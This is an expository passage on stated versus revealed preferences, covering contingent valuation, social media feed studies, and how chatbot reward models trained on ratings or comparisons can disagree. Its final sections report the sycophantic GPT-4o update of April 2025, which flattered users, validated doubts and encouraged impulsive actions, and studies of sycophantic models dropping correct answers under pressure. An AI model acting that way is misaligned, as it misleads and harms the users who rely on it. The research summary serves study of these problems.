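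But some of the gap probably comes from people's inexperience, or from a habit of asking for more than they would accept. Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller gaps when people had experience valuing the good, in real markets or through repeated trials, and when the method was incentive compatible. The form of the price also matters for bets. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' average payoff, while buying prices were close to it and produced fewer reversals.

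Analysts can test a gap between the answers to two forms of a question by giving people practice and an incentive-compatible procedure, then asking again. If the gap closes, the earlier answers were unreliable. If it remains, that is no reason to reject either question, and the analyst has to decide which one fits the situation. Suppose a developer wants to clear a wood. If the villagers own it, the analyst should use the amount they would accept for losing it, but if the developer owns it, the analyst should use the amount they would pay to save it. When the first amount is seven times the second, who owns the wood could decide whether it survives.

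### Hypothetical and paid answers

People often say they would pay more for something than they do when the payment is real, a difference known as hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that respondents overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of two.

Payment does not always change the answers. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave four standard tests of risk preference to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant differences between paid and unpaid versions. One possible reason is that people can express support for a good cause without spending anything by agreeing to an imaginary donation, but not by choosing between imaginary lotteries.

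*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies and found that several survey techniques reduce the bias. Researchers can warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, tell them that the results may affect a real decision, or have them choose among packages with different prices. They can also ask respondents how certain they are and count an unsure yes as a no. Despite a common belief that auctions reduce the bias, they did not reduce it much compared with more conventional methods such as a referendum vote. A later meta-analysis, *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023), found strong evidence that the certainty question can remove the bias completely or overcorrect for it.

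The most direct test is to ask a random part of the sample to pay real money. If those people offer much less than the others say they would, the hypothetical answers are a poor estimate of what people would pay. The answers could still give the correct ranking of the options if respondents exaggerate by a similar proportion for each one. This test is hardest to run where surveys are most needed, for goods such as a clean coastline that can't be sold to individuals.

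### Answers that ignore quantity, and the dispute over contingent valuation

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Taken literally, these answers imply that each bird was worth about ninety times as much when the plan saved 2,000 as when it saved 200,000. Respondents may have been stating their general support for protecting birds, almost regardless of the number saved. Defenders of such surveys replied that respondents were also told what percentage of all the birds each plan would save, and that the plans seemed similar because every percentage was small, about 2% at most.

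Contingent valuation surveys ask people what they would pay for goods that have no market. The method became a major legal issue after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson led a survey for the state of Alaska that estimated the loss to Americans at $2.8 billion, although most of them would never visit the coast. In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published opposing articles by Carson, who defended the method as practical, and Jerry Hausman, who called it hopeless.

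Hausman's three main objections were that respondents overstate what they would pay, ask far more to sell a good than they would pay to buy it, and change their answers too little when the quantity changes. He thought the last problem was the hardest to solve, and concluded that many respondents make up their answers on the spot. Carson replied that good surveys give people a reason to answer truthfully, by presenting the question as a vote that could affect both policy and their taxes. He also argued that leaving a good out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to valuing it at zero.

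The meta-analyses partly support Carson on the first two points. Penn and Hu's results show that better survey design can reduce exaggeration, and Tunçel and Hammitt's show that the gap between buying and selling prices also appears outside hypothetical surveys. This helps the case for the survey method, but the analyst still has to choose which price to use.

The dispute over quantity is about how much answers should change with it. Hjerpe, Hussain and Phillips (2015), in *Valuing type and scope of ecosystem conservation*, found that across studies people would pay more for more intensive conservation, but that each further increase added less. Carson's side can point out that people commonly value the first lake they save more than the tenth. Hausman's side can reply that the increase in people's answers might still be far too small.

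Hausman therefore favoured a stricter test, in which the values of the parts must add up to the value of the whole. Suppose one group would pay $30 to restore two lakes, and another would pay $25 to restore only the first. A third group, told that the first lake will be restored anyway, should then offer about $5 for the second, as long as the payments are small relative to income. If they offer $20, diminishing value cannot explain the discrepancy, because they were already assuming the first lake would be restored when they valued the second.

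The two sides still disagreed in 2017, when Robert Johnston and colleagues published detailed guidance on how to run such surveys well, and Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train published a book of studies criticising the method. An analyst can judge a particular survey without settling the general dispute. If separate groups give the same answer for very different quantities, or the values given for the parts add up to far more than the value given for the whole, the survey's dollar figure should not go into a cost-benefit calculation, though the survey may still show that people want the good protected. Hausman's most serious objection doesn't apply to a survey that passes both tests, but the analyst still needs to check for exaggeration and decide whether a buying or a selling price is appropriate.

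## When what people do differs from what they say they want

Better questions cannot resolve every conflict, because people can sincerely say they want one thing and regularly do another. Social media companies face this problem constantly. They rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent on a post. This method relies on revealed preferences, and researchers can compare the resulting feed with what the same users say they want to see.

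### What Twitter's algorithm showed people

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

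The recent tweets are a useful baseline because they also depend on which accounts a participant chose to follow. If the algorithm's selection were angry only because a participant followed angry people, the recent tweets would be just as angry. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the engagement feed scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference |
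|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | 0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | 0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | 0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

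Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall than the recent tweets, so the conflict is mostly about politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets that people wanted less. Yet people use Twitter more when the algorithm picks their tweets. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

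The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at one point in time. Their own politics could also have affected how angry or partisan they judged a tweet to be, but the pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets instead.

### Ranking posts by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan and hostile.

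These improvements may have a drawback. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A company that ranked posts this way might show people more of the views they already hold. It might not make them think better of their opponents either, since the researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds on that measure.

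This drawback may be avoidable. The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so polite tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The researchers also tried a version that favoured the less hostile tweet whenever two had the same score. This version greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

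*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* gives a more hopeful picture of what people ask for. Its 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, had one minute to interact with a mock feed of eight posts. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have it.

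In the main task, participants built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) rather than for themselves. Compared with a feed that ranked the posts by engagement, their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and had a similar mix of left and right. One participant placed Fox News and CNN side by side so that the user would not see only one kind of content.

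Stated preferences thus preserved political variety in this study but reduced it in the Twitter study. One reason may be that the researchers chose the 15 posts to include a range of views. Another is that the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while the young adults decided what somebody else should see. A person can think that a stranger should read both sides and still not want to do so herself. The researchers used fictional users partly so that participants would feel less pressure to make their own habits look good, but this also changed what the study measured.

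Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable. Their stated preference may have been sincere, but they needed help to act on it.

### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg and colleagues model how someone can spend an evening on videos she would rather not watch. In their model, an impulsive system and a reflective system share control of her choices. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time she expects to lose to impulse.

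As before, q is the probability that she still wants another video, and p the probability that impulse carries her on regardless. Let v be the value of each video she wants and W the value of what she could be doing instead. Her average gain from a session, as judged by the reflective system, is then

reflective value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term covers the videos she wants, each worth v − W more than the alternative. The second covers the extra videos she watches on impulse, which are worth nothing to her and each replace an alternative worth W.

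Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants five videos. The operator gradually makes the videos harder to stop watching, which raises p.

| p | Videos she wants | Videos impulse adds | Average session | Reflective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Time spent rises from five videos to nine while reflective value falls from 5 to 1. At p = 5/6, she would watch ten videos and gain nothing. Above that, she would expect to lose by opening the app, so she would stop using it. The operator's data would show engagement rising steadily until she quit.

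The operator could instead have found videos that she wanted more of. If p had stayed at 0 and q had risen to 0.875, she would have watched eight videos and gained 8. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.8, she also watches eight, but gains only 2.

Appealing to impulse isn't always bad for her, because gripping videos may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, reflective value climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55 and then starts to fall. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the party host who should put the potato chips elsewhere can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad.

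The model treats the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones. This assumes that considered preferences deserve more weight than impulsive ones, a moral judgment that the viewing data cannot confirm. The woman might enjoy her late-night videos and merely feel guilty about them the next day.

### Behaviour that conflicts with other behaviour

Some apparent conflicts between words and behaviour depend on which behaviour the analyst counts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. On average, users' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm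 amplified.

Replies may be the explanation. Likes and reposts matched users' stated values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, the average correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to posts to argue with them, yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that counts angry replies as signs of interest will show people more posts that anger them.

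Epstein and colleagues say they have not shown that this is the cause, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. A second study again found that the algorithm amplified values at odds with those of Democrats, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). Even so, an analyst who sees a conflict between replies and survey answers should check whether likes and follows agree with the survey. If they do, the replies are probably the misleading measure.

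Behaviour can also change with time. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describe a Facebook experiment that removed some ranking rules against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

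Platforms usually test a new feature for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short could have convinced Facebook that its users wanted clickbait. The workshop participants also reported that platforms can get people to return more often by using their answers to survey questions about individual posts. So people's behavior over a year may match what they say they want, even if their behavior on a given night doesn't.

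The feed also shapes some of the behaviour. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after switching the algorithm off. The accounts people follow therefore partly reflect the algorithm's influence. This complicates the Twitter audit, because the algorithm may already have influenced the tweets in the audit's baseline.

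### Why people would pay to leave together

A person who uses a platform every day for years may still wish it did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this wish in money among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked about deactivating TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks in three situations. The table shows the average answers of students who used the platform.

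| Who leaves the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Must be paid $55 | Must be paid $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also ask other participants on campus to leave | Must be paid $39 | Must be paid $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Averages can hide disagreement among users. In this case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on having the platform on campus. Students who did not use the platforms wanted them gone even more than users did.

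These answers had financial consequences, and because the researchers used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a student could not gain by misstating the payment she needed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the experiment, explains that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. For Instagram, participants put the chance of this at about 45%. This doubt doesn't seem to explain the result, because participants who thought the deactivation more likely valued the platform even less.

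A student can sincerely demand $55 to leave TikTok and also offer $24 to have it gone from the whole campus. If we treat the TikTok averages as one student's answers and set the value of a campus without TikTok at $0, her $24 offer means that using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She also needs $55 to quit while everyone else stays, so being the only one without it must be worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She would like nobody to use TikTok, but if others use it, she would much rather use it too.

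Her daily use therefore shows that she prefers joining in to being left out, but not that she is glad TikTok exists, because she has never been able to choose a campus without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and point out that it can catch people with perfect self-control. When they asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave as their main reason.

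The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and students placed a high positive value on keeping them. So neither a dislike of technology nor the way the researchers asked can fully explain the result. But the comparison with maps can't rule out that some students offered money because they disapproved of how other people use TikTok.

The two amounts are relevant to different decisions. A company that wants to know whether one user would miss her account should look at how much she would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. A university considering a campus-wide restriction should look at the value she places on everyone leaving. If the woman with the video app watches mainly to keep up with her friends, a personal time limit would do little good, but a limit that the whole group adopted might help.

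### Deciding which to trust

The usual argument for relying on behaviour is that saying one wants serious news takes almost no effort, whereas reading it takes time. Economists have traditionally preferred behaviour for this reason, and because respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Respondents may also give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. The woman may tell the survey that she wants to watch less simply because two hours a night sounds like a lot.

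Behavioural data is also much more plentiful than survey data. Every user leaves a record of clicks and viewing time, but few answer surveys, so companies have to estimate what everyone else would have said. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its estimates typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

However, a wish to look good does not explain some of the results above well. If the Twitter users had only wanted to seem fair-minded, they would have rejected attacks on their opponents as readily as attacks on their own side, and they did not. In the student experiment, people who said they would prefer a world without a platform also tended to pay more to have it switched off. Only 33% of TikTok users said in the survey that they would prefer a world without TikTok, but 60% placed a negative value on it when money was at stake. The two questions differ,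 since one concerned the whole world and the other four weeks on one campus, but these results show no sign that users exaggerated their dislike of TikTok to impress the researchers.

The argument for relying on what people say is that they often do things for reasons other than wanting to. The woman may open the app out of habit. She may give in to temptation at eleven at night and regret it in the morning. Or she may have nothing better to do, in which case her viewing shows that she prefers videos to boredom but not that she prefers them to an evening with friends.

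The operator can look for evidence that would tell these explanations apart.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | Offer her a one-hour limit that starts tonight | She says that she wants to watch less but declines the limit |
| Habit | Turn off autoplay, so that each new video takes a tap | She watches much less and does not turn autoplay back on |
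| Temptation | Let her set each evening's limit in the morning | She sets a limit in the morning and tries to lift it at night |
| Lack of alternatives | Give her something else to do, such as a free class with a friend | She goes, and doesn't make up the lost viewing later |
| Fear of being left out | Compare what she must be paid to leave alone with what she would pay for her friends to leave too | She wants money to leave alone but would pay for everyone to leave |

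None of these results would be conclusive. Many users ignore the controls platforms give them, and one participant in the news curation study complained that companies hide these controls in the settings. An unused limit is therefore weak evidence of insincerity unless she had a clear and easy chance to use it. She might also accept a limit to please whoever offered it, so it matters whether she keeps it for several weeks.

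It can also help to ask people how much they wanted to watch in a particular session and compare that with how much they watched, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. In the example above, a woman who wanted five videos and watched eight would have p/(1 − p) = 3, which gives p = 0.75. This calculation assumes her answer is accurate, so the operator should also ask how satisfied she was after sessions of different lengths. If her satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the model implies that the videos are valuable to her but hard to stop watching. The operator can also test this by inserting breaks, which should shorten her sessions considerably if impulse is keeping her there and have little effect otherwise.

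If the tests suggest that she gave a flattering survey answer, the operator has good reason to go by her viewing. If they suggest habit, her viewing is weak evidence of what she wants, and the survey is probably the better guide. If they suggest a lack of alternatives or a fear of being left out, her viewing and her survey answer can both be accurate, and the operator should ask which of her options it can change. The same reasoning applies when a person's choices contradict her written instructions to an AI agent.

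Temptation is the hardest case. If the woman sets a limit every morning and lifts it every night, both are things she does, and both may express what she wants at the time. More data on her behaviour could show how regularly this happens, but not which choice the app should follow.

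## When reward models trained on different feedback disagree

A chatbot developer can ask people to score each answer from 1 to 7 or to pick the better of two answers. Reward models trained on these two kinds of feedback may favour different answers, even if the same people supplied both. The developer then has to choose between the models, and that choice affects the chatbot's answers.

### Fitting and using a reward model

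Developers usually train reward models on ratings by regression. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then adjust the model to minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. If the rating is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.6, the squared difference is 0.04.

With comparisons, developers adjust the scores to make the raters' picks as probable as possible under the logit response model. In practice, they minimise the total, over all comparisons, of

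loss = −ln P(the answer the rater picked)

Suppose the model scores answer A one point above answer B, which implies a 73% chance that a rater picks A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, in which case fitting moves the two scores closer together. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) fitted reward models both ways. Before fitting the comparisons, they had to discard every pair that raters judged equal, because this formula doesn't allow ties.

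The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot write many answers to a request, perhaps 64, and give the user the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the chatbot writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights affect how the chatbot behaves. Both methods favor high-scoring answers, so they also tend to favor answers that the reward model scores too highly.

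Reward models can disagree even when the preferences behind the feedback are identical. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used the same known rewards to simulate six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. They used each kind to train AI agents on tasks such as making a simulated body walk or swim. Descriptions of good and bad situations generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked better for the swimming task.

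Reward models in use also differ considerably. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how several of them ranked answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of answer pairs the same way. Their average correlation with a ranking by human raters was only 0.29, which means agreement on about 65% of pairs, though the humans had also seen pictures.

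### Ratings against rankings

Bansal and colleagues collected human ratings and rankings of the same 500 pairs of chatbot answers. They treated the answer with the higher rating as the preferred one and checked whether the rankings agreed. The two formats disagreed on 59% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its detailed results show that this was the figure for GPT-3.5, which did the same task.)

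| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings agreed | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involved ties. Where both formats produced a winner, they picked opposite answers about a third of the time.

Different people did the rating and the ranking, so some of this disagreement is between annotators. Bansal and colleagues also found that one annotator's ranking matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and rankings in the table match 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The comparison is rough because the 63.1% figure pools three annotators on each side. Pooling should have reduced the noise and raised agreement,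 so the format probably had some effect of its own.

The annotators' explanations also suggest that the feedback format matters. In one case, annotators who ranked the two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated each answer separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. The formats also tended to conflict on pairs with closer ratings, where the choice probably mattered least to the user.

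Bansal and colleagues then used GPT-3.5's ratings and rankings to train two kinds of reward model. For each of 553 new requests, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers. Human judges compared the chosen answers with answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the chatbot's win rate.

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people ranked the answers | Gain when people rated them |
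|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The model trained on rankings looked much better when people judged by ranking, but the two models scored almost the same when people judged by rating. Their 0.7-point gap on 553 requests could easily be due to chance. A developer who tested both models with rankings alone would have seen a clear winner, partly because of the choice of test.

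### Later work on feedback formats

Newer research supports the view that comparisons give a more consistent order. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of different annotators by having the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, on qualities such as composition and brush technique. On a scale where 1 means that all the experts produced the same ranking, agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. The ratings also showed whether a painting was any good, which the comparisons did not.

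Companies increasingly use AI models as judges, and these judges are also more consistent when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), even the lower bounds for the reliability of comparisons (0.82 and 0.93) exceeded every figure for single scores (0.60 to 0.80). But the judges favoured whichever answer came first by an average of 8.6 percentage points, so developers need to run each comparison in both orders.

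Consistent comparisons can still reward the wrong things. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that AI judges had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the altered answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but when they scored each answer separately, their preference reversed in only 9% of cases. This may be partly because direct comparison magnifies small differences in style. The percentages may not apply to human judges.

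People are also inconsistent within a single format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was only 75 comparisons, but it suggests that developers should record how strongly people prefer an answer and rely less on weak preferences. Changing the format may not help with contested cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models matched human judgements less well where annotators disagreed, whether the humans gave ratings or comparisons.

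Some of the feedback may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often answer because the task requires an answer, for instance when rating a routine greeting. Excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any annotators will reverse some close votes, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency pushed results in a particular direction, which random error would not do.

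A consistency check can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. One annotator may always read "helpful" as informative, while another always reads it as emotionally supportive. Both will look reliable, but a reward model trained on their pooled answers will measure a mixture of the two qualities. The developer can prevent some of this by asking about each quality separately.

### Pooling people who care by different amounts

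Ratings and comparisons can also conflict even when everyone answers without error. Suppose 100 people judge a short answer, A, and a detailed answer, B. Sixty of them rate A one point higher, and forty rate B three points higher. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B's average rating is 0.6 points higher.

A wins the comparisons by 60 to 40, so a reward model fitted to these comparisons would score A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But B has the higher average rating, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. No rater has contradicted themselves, and collecting more feedback of either kind would only confirm both results.

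The developer can identify this cause by converting each person's ratings into a pick. If the converted ratings also favour A by 60 to 40, the two formats give the same preference for every person, and the conflict comes entirely from how the developer pooled people's answers.

Whether B should win depends partly on whether three points mean the same thing to everyone. The people who prefer B may care more, or they may just use more of the scale. The developer could divide each person's ratings by that person's usual spread, but this would also erase real differences in how much people care. If these were the only two answers, dividing would make everyone's preference count equally, and A would win again.

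The same problem arises with a single person's preferences across several requests. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. For example, almost everyone will pick an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so they can't show that the second improvement matters far more.

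Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. This took only about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained on comparisons, though this test favoured the first model by using the kind of data it was trained on. The first model also did better on a separate benchmark. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts are probably too high.

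### Summed reward and regret

A reward model also depends on what the developer assumes people are judging. This matters most when they compare sequences of actions, such as two clips of a car being driven. The common assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward, counting only what happens during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results,

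regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

Here, "value" is the total reward the driver could still collect by making the best decisions from that point on.

Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One speeds towards it and is about to crash when the clip ends. The other starts in danger of crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 5 points for a scrape and 100 for a crash.

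| Clip | Value at start | Reward during clip | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip is better by summed reward (0 against −5), but the second is better by regret (0 against 100), and most people would probably agree with regret. If people choose the second clip and the developer assumes they judged by summed reward, the only way to fit their choice is to give scraping the wall a higher reward than speeding towards it. The car could then learn to scrape walls, even though nobody wanted it to.

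Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, which comparisons based on summed reward do not guarantee. In an experiment with a simple delivery game, regret also predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned using regret led to behaviour closer to what people wanted.

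Regret has weaknesses too. It assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar field. It also assumes that they judge decisions by their quality and not by luck, so they would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even if it won. People can judge by either, and the wording of the question may influence which they use.

The choice between the two has mattered little for chatbots so far, because raters usually judge one answer at a time. It will matter more as developers collect feedback on long conversations and on agents that carry out many steps.

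### Training people to fit the response model

Developers usually look for a response model that fits people, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to answer as the response model assumes. They taught participants how many points each event in a delivery game was worth, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. The table shows the results of trying to steer participants towards comparing routes by summed reward or by regret.

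| Intervention | Effect on people's answers |
|---|---|
| Showing each route's summed reward or regret | Answers fitted the chosen model better |
| Teaching people to calculate one of them | Answers fitted better in the same game; in a new game, only the summed-reward training had an effect |
| Changing the wording of the question | Significant effects only for some models in some settings |

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Participants trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method.

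Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people used their underlying rewards to compare routes, but not the rewards themselves. This is plausible in a game where the researchers set the points, because they can check the rewards they infer against the correct ones. By that test, training people on regret improved measurement. Training them on summed reward made their answers fit the assumed response model better but did not improve measurement, because the rewards learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. A good fit between answers and the response model is therefore not enough to show that measurement has improved.

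Outside a game, there are no correct rewards to check against. After training, a passenger who dislikes reckless driving might count only delays and damage, and stop objecting to a driver who was reckless but lucky. Her answers would fit the summed-reward model better because she had left out something she cares about. If she had no settled view of good driving beforehand, the training might help form one.

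To check whether training changes people's preferences or only how they express them, a developer could teach one group of people to judge by summed reward and another by regret, then fit the matching reward model to each group's answers. If both reward models lead to similar behaviour, the training probably changed only how people expressed their preferences. If the behaviour differs, the developer could show both behaviours to people who had no training and ask which they prefer.

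### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought other changes, including better use of memory, might have contributed.

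Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which tracked their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used ChatGPT. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

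The testers' warning was vague. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its launch checks did not test for it. The testers could judge the model against those guidelines, whereas a thumbs-up records only that a user liked one answer. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

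OpenAI now says it will block a launch because of testers' concerns even if user trials look good. One case can't show how often such testers are right, and a company that always sided with them could ignore its users. OpenAI also withdrew the update partly because of user feedback. The conflict was partly between a small trial and what OpenAI saw after wide release, so a longer trial might have helped.

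### Why people rate flattering answers highly

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two controlled experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic AI more.

People may prefer an AI for reasons other than its advice. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice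 gave the most useful advice.

The latest experiments suggest that extra flattery does not always raise ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one AI model four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Separate tests measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one.

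| Version | Right answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

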